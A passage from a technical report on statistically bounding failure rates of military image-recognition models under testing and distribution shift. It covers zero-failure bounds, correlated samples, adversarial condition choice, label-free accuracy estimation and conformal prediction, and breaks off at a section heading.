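The 95% is the test's minimum chance of failing a model with a miss rate of 1% or more, not the probability that a model that passes has a lower miss rate. If an army tested 100 such bad models this way, about five could pass.

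Small tests support only weak claims. In the Ukrainian drone trial described earlier, a company passed if it hit the vehicle on its first two flights. By the same formula, two successes in two flights rule out only failure rates above 78%.

Someone must also decide which failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that an authority set this rate before any testing and certify a system only if the upper limit on its failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate. It compares the choice to civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which came from decades of expert deliberation rather than a technical calculation.

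### Tests with some failures

When a model misses k of n vehicles, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of miss rates that fit the result. If K is the number of misses in a repeat of the test, its limits solve

P(K ≥ k, given p_low) = 0.025

P(K ≤ k, given p_high) = 0.025

where K follows the binomial distribution, P(K = j) = C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials from n. At the lower limit, a result with so many misses would be rare, and at the upper limit, a result with so few would be. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. For the made-up model in the first section, which missed 25 of 100 vehicles, it runs from 16.9% to 34.7%.

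For an upper limit alone, the whole 5% goes into the second equation, which becomes the zero-failure formula when there are no misses. Each miss raises the number of trials needed, as the table shows. The middle column comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software in simulation, and the last column applies the same method to a stricter target.

| Failures | Trials to show a rate below 5%, at 90% confidence | Trials to show a rate below 1%, at 95% confidence |
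|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |

Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is low. To estimate the rate to within 20% of its value, testers need to see about 96 failures. At a miss rate of 1%, that requires testing about 9,600 vehicles.

### Testing until the model passes

These numbers apply when testers choose the number of trials in advance and report the result whatever it is. Suppose instead that developers test a model on 299 new vehicles, see a miss, make a change that doesn't help, and try again with another 299. If the true miss rate stays at 1%, each round has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the model has about a 50% chance of getting one within 14 rounds. Reporting only the perfect round would be misleading, even though each round used new images.

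A more cautious approach keeps the earlier results and assumes that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites such a calculation for safety-critical software. The software needed 4,602 trials if none failed, but 9,229 in total if one did.

Newer methods let testers check the result after every trial. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can often repair or plan around known faults, so unknown ones matter most in deciding whether to stop testing.

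In simplified form, the method is an imaginary bet that this chance is below some value u. Each trial without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1 + λu, where λ is the share staked, and each trial with one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the true chance is u or more, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Testers can therefore stop as soon as it reaches that amount. With u at 1% and everything staked, this takes 302 trials without a new kind of failure, only three more than the fixed test. But one new kind of failure would wipe out 99% of the money. The full method therefore averages over many values of λ instead of relying on one, and also over different starting points.

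On records of people's sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checks. It assumes that all the trials come from the same fixed distribution the system will meet in use. An army could use it to decide when it had seen most of the ways its model fails on current vehicles, but its limits would not cover failures caused by a disguise the enemy invents later.

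### Why 3,000 frames can be worth 59 trials

Frames of the same vehicle tend to succeed or fail together, because they share its paint, surroundings and lighting. If a test has n frames, m of each vehicle, and the correlation between the results for two frames of the same vehicle is ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 3,000 frames of 30 vehicles, m is 100 frames per vehicle. If the correlation between frames of the same vehicle is 0.5, the test is equivalent to 3,000/50.5, or about 59, independent trials. A perfect score then supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 5%, whereas 3,000 independent frames would support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

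Filming the same vehicles for longer hardly helps. With 300 frames of each vehicle, the effective sample size rises from 59.4 to 59.8, and it can never exceed 60, the number of vehicles divided by the correlation. The same 3,000 frames spread over 300 vehicles would be equivalent to about 545 independent trials and support an upper limit of about 0.55% on the miss rate. To show a miss rate below 1% at this correlation, testers need at least 150 different vehicles.

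A perfect score also leaves the correlation ρ unknown, since every frame has the same result. Testers have to take ρ from an earlier test with failures or assume a value. The formula is also an approximation, because it matches the variance of an average, not the exact chance of a perfect score. A safer choice is to pick one frame of each vehicle at random and ignore the rest, which gives 30 trials and a limit of 9.5%.

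Test results for different vehicles can also be correlated, for example if testers photograph them all on one sunny afternoon. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can greatly change what a test supports.

### Carrying a bound to new conditions

Suppose that a case, described in enough detail, has the same chance of failure in the test and the field, but some cases are more common in the field. If no case is more than W times as likely there as in the test, then

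field risk ≤ W × test risk

because each case adds at most W times as much to the field average as to the test average. With W at 10, showing a field miss rate below 1% requires a test miss rate below 0.1%, and so 2,995 trials without a miss instead of 299.

Another limit uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and the field give to any set of cases:

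field risk ≤ test risk + TV

The made-up detector from earlier misses 2% of vehicles in the open and 40% under trees, and 1% of the test vehicles were under trees. The table gives its actual miss rate and both limits as the share of vehicles under trees rises.

| Vehicles under trees in the field | Actual miss rate | Limit from W | Limit from TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
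| 10% | 5.8% | 24% | 11% |
| 100% | 40% | none | none |

The limit from TV is lower here, but it cannot fall below the TV distance. If the detector had instead passed 2,995 trials without a miss, and the share of vehicles under trees had risen from 1% to 10%, the limit from W would be 1% and the limit from TV about 9%.

Testers who know the new mix of conditions can do better by measuring each condition separately and reweighting the results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. If 30% of vehicles in the field were under trees, they would calculate a miss rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%. Li and colleagues also extend their method to cases where the difference between test and field is known.

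Testers are unlikely to know the mix of inputs an adversary will present, and that mix may change in response to the model. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a similar problem in electricity grids, where the controller's actions change the conditions in which a screening model operates. Reweighting would require the ratio between new and old probabilities, which is unknown, so the method checks a fresh sample from the new conditions instead.

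Reweighting also fails if the images stay the same but their correct labels change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested changes in proportions and changes in labels on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of the total, its precision fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored it to 94%, though the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When only the correct outcomes changed, the inputs contained no information that reweighting could use. Good decoys cause the same problem, because an image that would once have shown a tank may now show a decoy.

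### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit that does not require the probability of every case. Such a requirement is hopeless for images, because nobody can accurately estimate the total variation distance between two arbitrary distributions from a finite sample. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a picture contains a vehicle. For a model h from a family of models H, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

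ε_field(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + ½ d(test, field) + λ

Here ε is the error rate. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree in the test and how often they disagree in the field. The model h* has the smallest sum of test error and field error in the family, and λ is that sum.

The proof compares h with h*. The field error of h is at most the field error of h* plus the two models' rate of disagreement in the field. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the test plus half the divergence. The two models can disagree in the test only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in the test is at most the sum of their test errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With a test error of 2%, half the divergence equal to 10% and λ equal to 5%, the field error is at most 17%.

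The bound is appealing because d depends only on images, not labels, so an army could in principle estimate it from unlabelled drone video. But λ depends on the correct labels in the field, and the whole problem can be hidden in it. For example, adding perfect decoys may change the images very little and leave d small. The errors the decoys cause in every model working from images alone then appear only in λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making the two sets of images more alike cannot fix this if the best shared model is bad.

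The divergence is also a problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that the same two sets of data can have very different divergences for different families of models. A large network can represent many decision rules, so some pair of rules is likely to disagree much more on one set than on the other, which makes the divergence large. Finding the pair with the largest difference is impractical for neural networks, and a search that misses it underestimates the divergence, so the result is no longer a safe limit.

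Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds of this general kind. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contained a term that nobody can estimate without labelled field data. They calculated four bounds for networks on two simple tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with X-rays. At first, every bound allowed an error rate above 100%.

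Much of the excess came from a penalty for how far training moves the network's weights from a starting guess. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced it by using part of the data to make a better guess and the rest to calculate the bound. Some bounds then became tight, and the best of those they could estimate used reweighted test data. But this required assuming that the correct label for a given image stays the same and that every image possible in the field is also possible in the test. No statistical test can verify the first assumption, and a contested environment will often violate the second.

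DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* programme is testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system can do and when. It aims for guarantees that extend to new situations. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract to develop an evaluation framework and run tests for the programme. Both describe plans, and neither gives a failure-rate bound for any model.

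### Conditions that the test left out

If a kind of case never appears in the test but does appear in the field, W is infinite. The total variation distance is at least the share of field cases of this kind. Suppose 10% of enemy vehicles carry a net that the testers have never seen. The overall miss rate could then be up to about 10 percentage points higher than the rate estimated from the test. The test sets no limit below 100% on the miss rate for netted vehicles, and the enemy can put the net on every vehicle.

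Suppose two battlefields are identical in every condition the test covered, but a certain lumpy shape under an unfamiliar net is a launcher on one and a pile of logs on the other. The model receives the same image and gives the same answer on both, so it is wrong on one of them. No amount of data from the tested conditions can show which battlefield the model will be used on, and a better formula would not solve this.

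Extending a result to untested conditions requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) assumes that passing a test is also evidence of safety in similar cases, and that this evidence extends further when the case is less risky. Enough passed tests can then cover the whole range of conditions. The assumption may be reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes safely at both 40 and 50 kilometres an hour is unlikely to do much worse at 45.

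Assuming that performance will be similar under neighbouring conditions is especially risky for a recognition model. On radar, a turn of 1.5 degrees can make two strong echoes cancel out, and a computed pattern on a car can hide it from a model that would detect it in any ordinary paint. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned against relying on such continuity for software in general, because software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under steadily increasing stress. Results from neighbouring conditions may still be a good guide to a model's usual performance, but they are less reliable when an adversary is looking for the exceptions.

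### When the adversary chooses the conditions

If condition c makes up a share q_c of field cases and the model misses a share r_c of vehicles in it, the overall miss rate is

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q_k r_k ≤ max(r₁, …, r_k)

An adversary who controls how often each condition occurs can raise the average miss rate to that of the worst condition, so a bound on the average may be far too low. If 299 vehicles drawn at random from 20 equally common conditions produce no misses, the average miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. But each condition contributes only a twentieth of the average, so the miss rate in the worst one could still be almost 20%.

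To bound all 20 conditions at once, testers can divide the 5% chance of error among them, leaving 0.25% for each. The equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0025

and showing a miss rate below 1% takes 597 trials without a miss in every condition, or 11,940 in all. The results for different conditions don't have to be independent, so testers can reuse the same vehicles under each. Within a condition, however, the earlier problem with repeated frames still applies. At a correlation of 0.5, each condition needs at least 299 different vehicles.

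The number of trials needed per condition grows slowly as testers add conditions, but the total grows quickly. Five factors with four settings each, such as viewing angle, distance, weather, background and type of cover, make 1,024 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in every combination takes 988 trials in each, or about a million altogether. Testers might shorten the list by excluding combinations that the adversary can't reach or afford, or by narrowing the operating envelope, but the result then depends on the threat model. Choosing the conditions well is a task for operational testing.

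A broadly defined condition can also include a narrower one with a higher failure rate. If "under a net" covers ten kinds of net and the adversary can choose among them, the average failure rate over nets can understate the rate in deployment, just as the average over all conditions can.

### Very low failure rates

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to how rare a failure has to be. To show that its model mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in a million for a launcher, an army would have to test it on about 3 million independent civilian vehicles without such a mistake. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars have argued about requirements like this for decades.

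Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. At that failure rate, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take about 114 years to produce the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Each further improvement takes longer because the remaining faults are rarer. Developers who retrain a recognition model after every miss should expect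 something similar, even if the adversary changes nothing.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long software that has run for t₀ hours without failure will keep running. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure.

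In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing that the cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars did no worse on those.

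When two models check each other, the only direct way to show how rarely both fail is to test the pair as one system. If each missed one vehicle in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes failure by the other more likely. A well-hidden tank, for example, is hard for both models. Experiments with separately written programs found some gain, though much less than independence would give. Showing directly that the pair reaches one in a million again takes about 3 million trials.

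Proving a program correct on some of its inputs can reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers 99% of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, testers can concentrate on the remaining 1% and need about 30 million runs. This requires knowing exactly how often each input occurs and having a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for many programs but not for "this image contains a tank".

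None of these arguments sets the same limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the scoring were right. A recognition model could be tested on 3 billion simulated tanks, but the resulting bound on its failure rate would apply only to simulated tanks. In the radar experiments, one method scored 91% when trained on one set of simulated images and 20% when trained on a less accurate set.

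### Starting from earlier evidence

A common objection to these calculations is that they ignore everything except the test. Lorenzo Strigini raises it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list about Kalra and Paddock's work. He argues that nobody would develop a self-driving car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the test driving adds to the confidence people already have.

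Bayesian inference combines earlier confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few probabilities. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with them gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before testing, that a model's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to show that it is below 1%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.1% if the assessor is right and only just reaches 1% if not. After n trials without a miss, the probability that the rate is below 1% is then at least

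θ(0.999)ⁿ / [θ(0.999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.99)ⁿ]

The table shows how many trials are needed to bring this to 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the test from the usual 299 trials to 83, while weak evidence nearly doubles the usual number. The shorter test is also easier for a bad model to pass. A model that misses 2% of vehicles has a 19% chance of detecting 83 in a row, but only a 0.2% chance of detecting 299 in a row.

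What the assessor claims matters as much as their confidence in it. If the only claim is 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, no number of successful trials will raise that confidence, because in the worst case the two possible rates are just below and just above 1%, where the test can't tell them apart. A single miss can reduce the conservative probability to zero, because the worst case for the favourable possibility is then a miss rate of zero, which the miss has disproved. To avoid this, the assessor also needs evidence that the model is good but not perfect.

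Salako and Muhammad show how many more trials this caution can require. Their example requires a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 uses without failure. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing, 4,602 successful trials are enough. When they kept only two or three facts about that starting belief and assumed the worst case for the rest, the number rose to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on which facts they kept. Much of the apparent strength of the shorter test came from details of the starting belief that an assessor might be unable to defend.

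It is hard to find earlier evidence that justifies a high θ for a recognition model. A record of successful projects helps only a little. If a team's last five detectors all met their targets and nothing else is known, a formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the next one will too. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. The landmine detectors described earlier did well in Italy, but those results were a very poor guide to their performance in the United States. Past success is an even weaker basis for θ when an adversary deliberately changes the conditions.

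## Can failures be estimated or caught without labelled field data?

An army can often collect thousands of images from the field before it knows what they show. A drone can film a wood in an afternoon, but it may take weeks of analysis, or the capture of the position, to find out whether a dark shape in the footage was a launcher. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for radar, where operators can't verify uncooperative targets in real time. If unlabelled images were enough to estimate accuracy, a commander could learn that a model was failing before relying on it, and developers would know when to retrain it.

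Estimates made without labelled field data can be good when the shift is the kind the method assumes. On sea radar, the best method tested by Zang and colleagues was off by about 2 percentage points on average. But no method works for every shift, and an adversary can choose a shift that breaks the method's assumption. A model can also decline cases where its confidence is low, but after a change in image source, one model had to decline 98% of cases to reach 95% accuracy on the rest.

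### Extrapolating from test accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the results fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(field accuracy) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a were 1 and b were −0.8, for example, a model that scored 90% on the test would score about 68% in the field, and one that scored 95% would score about 80%. The line explained 98% of the variation among 162 satellite-image models that were tested on later years and scored on their worst region.

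The linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on new data does not always hold. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% test accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The landmine detectors described earlier also fit this relationship poorly, since the best ones in Italy were often not the best in the United States.

Fitting the line also takes labelled field data for at least a few models. A label-free version replaces accuracy with agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, and assumes that agreement follows the same line. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this and nine other label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its ordering of the models and the order of their true accuracy, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the reverse. The agreement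 method scored 0.86 on the satellite images and 0.51 on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On the tissue slides, where the accuracy line had also failed, it scored −0.64.

Both versions work only if the shift harms different models in a regular way, but an adversary can target one model. For example, Liang and colleagues computed a pattern against YOLOv3 that harmed it more than the other detectors they tested, so results from the others would have made YOLOv3 look safer than it was.

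### Averaging or thresholding confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence scores. For the US Air Force recogniser described earlier, this would have given about 90%, far above its actual accuracy on the new data.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a confidence threshold to estimate a model's error rate on unlabelled images. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its labelled test images. The developers find the confidence level that 10% of the test images fall below, say 0.7. If 35% of the unlabelled field images fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate in the field is 35%. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, but the relation between low confidence and error has to be the same in the field as in the test data. In their experiments,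 this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, thresholded confidence ranked models well on the satellite images (0.96) and on photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar faults (0.95 on one set). It scored only 0.50 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers selected because a strong model misclassified them. ImageNet-A is the benchmark's closest match to images chosen by an adversary. Only one of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on it, a method that checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered.

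### Comparing the mix of answers

Zang and colleagues explain why confidence methods tend to overestimate performance. Average confidence in effect compares the model's output with the model's own answers. No other set of labels would fit that output better, so the estimated error is the lowest possible.

One correction to error estimates based on average confidence compares the model's output with the mix of classes in the training data. Suppose half of the training echoes came from ships and half from waves. In rougher seas, the model labels 20 of 100 new echoes as ships and 80 as waves, each with 95% confidence. The average confidence therefore gives an estimated error rate of 5%. But if half of the new echoes still come from ships, the model has missed at least 30 of them, so its error rate is at least 30%.

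Optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, makes this correction automatically. It assigns 50 "ship" labels and 50 "waves" labels to the 100 outputs, where the penalty for a label is one minus the probability the model gave it. In the example, 70 outputs get the label the model favoured, with a penalty of 0.05 each, and 30 get the other label, with a penalty of 0.95 each. The average penalty, 0.32, is the estimated error rate. A second version instead uses the share of penalties above a threshold set on labelled data, so that a few extreme outputs can't distort the estimate.

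Zang and colleagues tested the methods on 71 hourly recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, which tracked buoys and passing cargo ships for three days in varying seas. They added echoes from one simulated target. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points, weighting low and high true error rates equally.

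| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence methods were worst when the detector was failing badly, which is when an operator most needs a warning. The correction worked much better here, but it assumes the mix of classes stays the same, which was reasonable for one radar watching one stretch of water over three days.

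An adversary can easily change the mix of objects. If only 20 of the 100 echoes really came from ships, the model could be right every time and the estimated error rate would still be 32%. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. Suppose an enemy hides 30 of its 50 vehicles, and 30 of the 50 other objects are good decoys. The model still reports 50 vehicles, so the estimate stays at 5%, but 60 of the model's 100 answers are wrong. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged.

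The benchmark by Yu and colleagues contains a related failure. On pictures of waterbirds over land, a similar transport method ranked models almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −0.96. The method assumes a mix of waterbirds and land birds, but every bird in that test was a waterbird. The method therefore probably rated a model that mistook some of them for land birds above one that got them all right.

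### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that these failures are unavoidable. Even perfect knowledge of the labelled test distribution and the distribution of field images does not determine an arbitrary model's field accuracy without further assumptions. Those assumptions must be strong enough to fix P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, in the field. Anyone who knew P(y | x) could also construct the best possible model, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as the recognition problem itself.

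For example, suppose a model reports a vehicle wherever a thermal image shows a warm spot. In the test, 600 of 1,000 patches of ground have a warm spot, and the model is wrong on 200 of the 1,000. In the field, 840 of 1,000 patches have a warm spot. The table shows two situations that would produce exactly those field images.

| | Warm, vehicle | Warm, no vehicle | Cold, vehicle | Cold, no vehicle | Error rate |
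|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 20% |
| Field, more vehicles have arrived | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 12% |
| Field, the crew is aiming at warm spots | 630 | 210 | 20 | 140 | 23% |

In the row with more vehicles, only the class frequencies have changed, so vehicles look the same as before. In the row where the crew aims at warm spots, the drone sees more warm spots, but each is as likely to be a vehicle as it was in the test. The images and the model's outputs are identical in both rows, yet the error rate is almost twice as high in one as in the other. An enemy with heated decoys and insulated vehicles could push the error rate close to 100% without changing the images.

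A few labels would help more than any amount of further video. If someone checked 50 of the warm patches at random, about 48 would contain vehicles in the first situation and about 38 in the second. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on label-free estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the change, and in a contested environment the enemy may be the only one who knows that source.

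### Detecting unfamiliar images

Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy does not show which answers to distrust. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ship images from one radar satellite and tested them on images from another. One classifier was right 64.5% of the time, but only because most of the ships were cargo ships. It recognised 99.8% of those and none of the tankers or fishing vessels.

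Open-set recognition, described in the section on decoys, is meant to catch failures one image at a time. Awais and colleagues left one ship type out of training and tested whether several measures of unfamiliarity scored it higher than the known types. They report the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

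The most useful measures used distance in the network's feature space, but the results depended heavily on the ship and the satellite. When tankers were the missing type, distance to the nearest class average scored 88% on images with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and 48% at about 20 metres. Another common method, which randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes, scored between 49% and 52% throughout, perhaps because the team applied it only to the last few layers. Each of these figures comes from the best of six networks, and an operator would not know in advance which network to choose.

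Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied unknown objects, including unfamiliar types of aircraft, that are so similar to known ones that ordinary classifiers accept them with high confidence. Their method requires separate evidence that an image belongs to the predicted class. It accepted far fewer of these objects while rejecting the same share of known ones, but the test didn't include objects designed to defeat it.

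### Declining the hard cases

A system that can abstain answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other images to a person. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but increases the share of images that people must review.

*From Benchmark to Deployment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of samples that a model for identifying fabric types would need to pass to a person. On familiar kinds of photograph, the model was right 85.5% of the time, and sending about 21% of the samples to a person gave the lowest total cost of errors and checking. On archive photographs with different framing and visible rulers, its accuracy fell to 58.0%, and it had to decline 98.4% of the samples to be right on 95% of those it accepted.

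The team then trained the model on images with more varied scale and framing, and averaged its answers over three crops from the centre of each photograph. Accuracy on the archive photographs rose to 72.8%, and the model could accept 32.7% of cases while keeping 95% accuracy on them. But finding the threshold that gives 95% accuracy requires labels from the new source, so an operator without them would not know where to set it.

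The experiment shows how quickly abstention can become impractical after a modest change in the photographs, although it used fabric samples rather than tanks and nobody was trying to fool the model. If a drone unit collected 10,000 images a day and its model declined 98.4% of them, people would have to examine 9,840. Abstention also can't catch a vehicle that a detector missed, because there is no report to decline.

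### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version that works with any trained model. Developers set aside n labelled images that they did not use in training. They give each one a score that is high when the model does poorly on it, such as one minus the probability the model gave the true class. To include the right class at least 1 − α of the time, they calculate

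k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and take the k-th smallest score, q, as the limit. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score would be at most q.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. An image that the model rates 55% T-72, 30% T-62 and 15% truck gets the set "T-72 or T-62".

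The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The set contains the true class exactly when the new image's score is at most q, and this happens exactly when that score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. If there are no ties,

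P(set contains the true class) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this is 90/100. Ties can only raise the probability.

The proof holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets, and a set that lists every vehicle type is correct but useless. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports fairly small sets for aerial images without a shift, averaging about two of seven classes at 90% coverage. Coverage is the share of all images whose set contains the right answer, so if 10% of vehicles are under nets, 90% coverage could mean 100% for the others and zero for those under nets.

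### Weighting when the shift is known

If only the mix of images changes, the reweighting described in the previous section can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each image the weight

w(x) = P_field(x) / P_test(x)

The limit q is then the score at which the weights, added up from the lowest score, reach a share 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new image, which is treated as having an infinite score. The weights don't depend on labels, so developers can estimate them from unlabelled field images.

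Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 90.2% without a shift, 82.2% after they changed the mix of conditions, and 90.8% with the correct weights. But weighting makes the calibration data less informative. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images show woodland, but half of the field images do. The woodland images get a weight of 5 and the others about 0.56. The 100 images are then only about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones, by the usual approximation (Σw)²/Σw².

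Weighting can't correct for a sensor or scene unlike those in the calibration images. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, studied such a case with a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation. They calibrated it on computer-generated images and tested it on photographs of a mock-up. With a target of 90%, coverage was 80.4% in diffuse light and 66.0% under a direct lamp. Some failures could be detected because the set was empty, meaning that no position fitted all the limits. But under the lamp, 18.1% of the photographs got a normal-looking set that did not contain the right answer.

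The team then used unlabelled photographs to make the calibration images look more realistic without changing the satellite's position, so the labels stayed correct. Coverage rose to between 92% and 94%, and the share of failures without a warning fell to about 3%. However, the sets became much larger. In two example photographs, the radius of the typical circle around a predicted point on the satellite grew from about 11 pixels to around 100.

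This repair needs field images that resemble future ones, and Chenni and colleagues had photographs from the same laboratory setups as the test images. They also stress that they measured the new coverage but cannot guarantee it. Coverage can fall short of the target by as much as the total variation distance, introduced in the previous section, between the scores on the altered images and those on real ones. Measuring that distance requires labelled real images.

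In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled field images, using the model's own predictions as labels. They prove lower bounds on coverage that hold only if the appearance of each class changes by no more than a stated amount. Their method also produces larger prediction sets.

Detecting a shift is not enough to determine its effect. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard tests detected a shift in all eight prediction tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how far coverage fell (a correlation of at most 0.19).

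### What an adversary breaks

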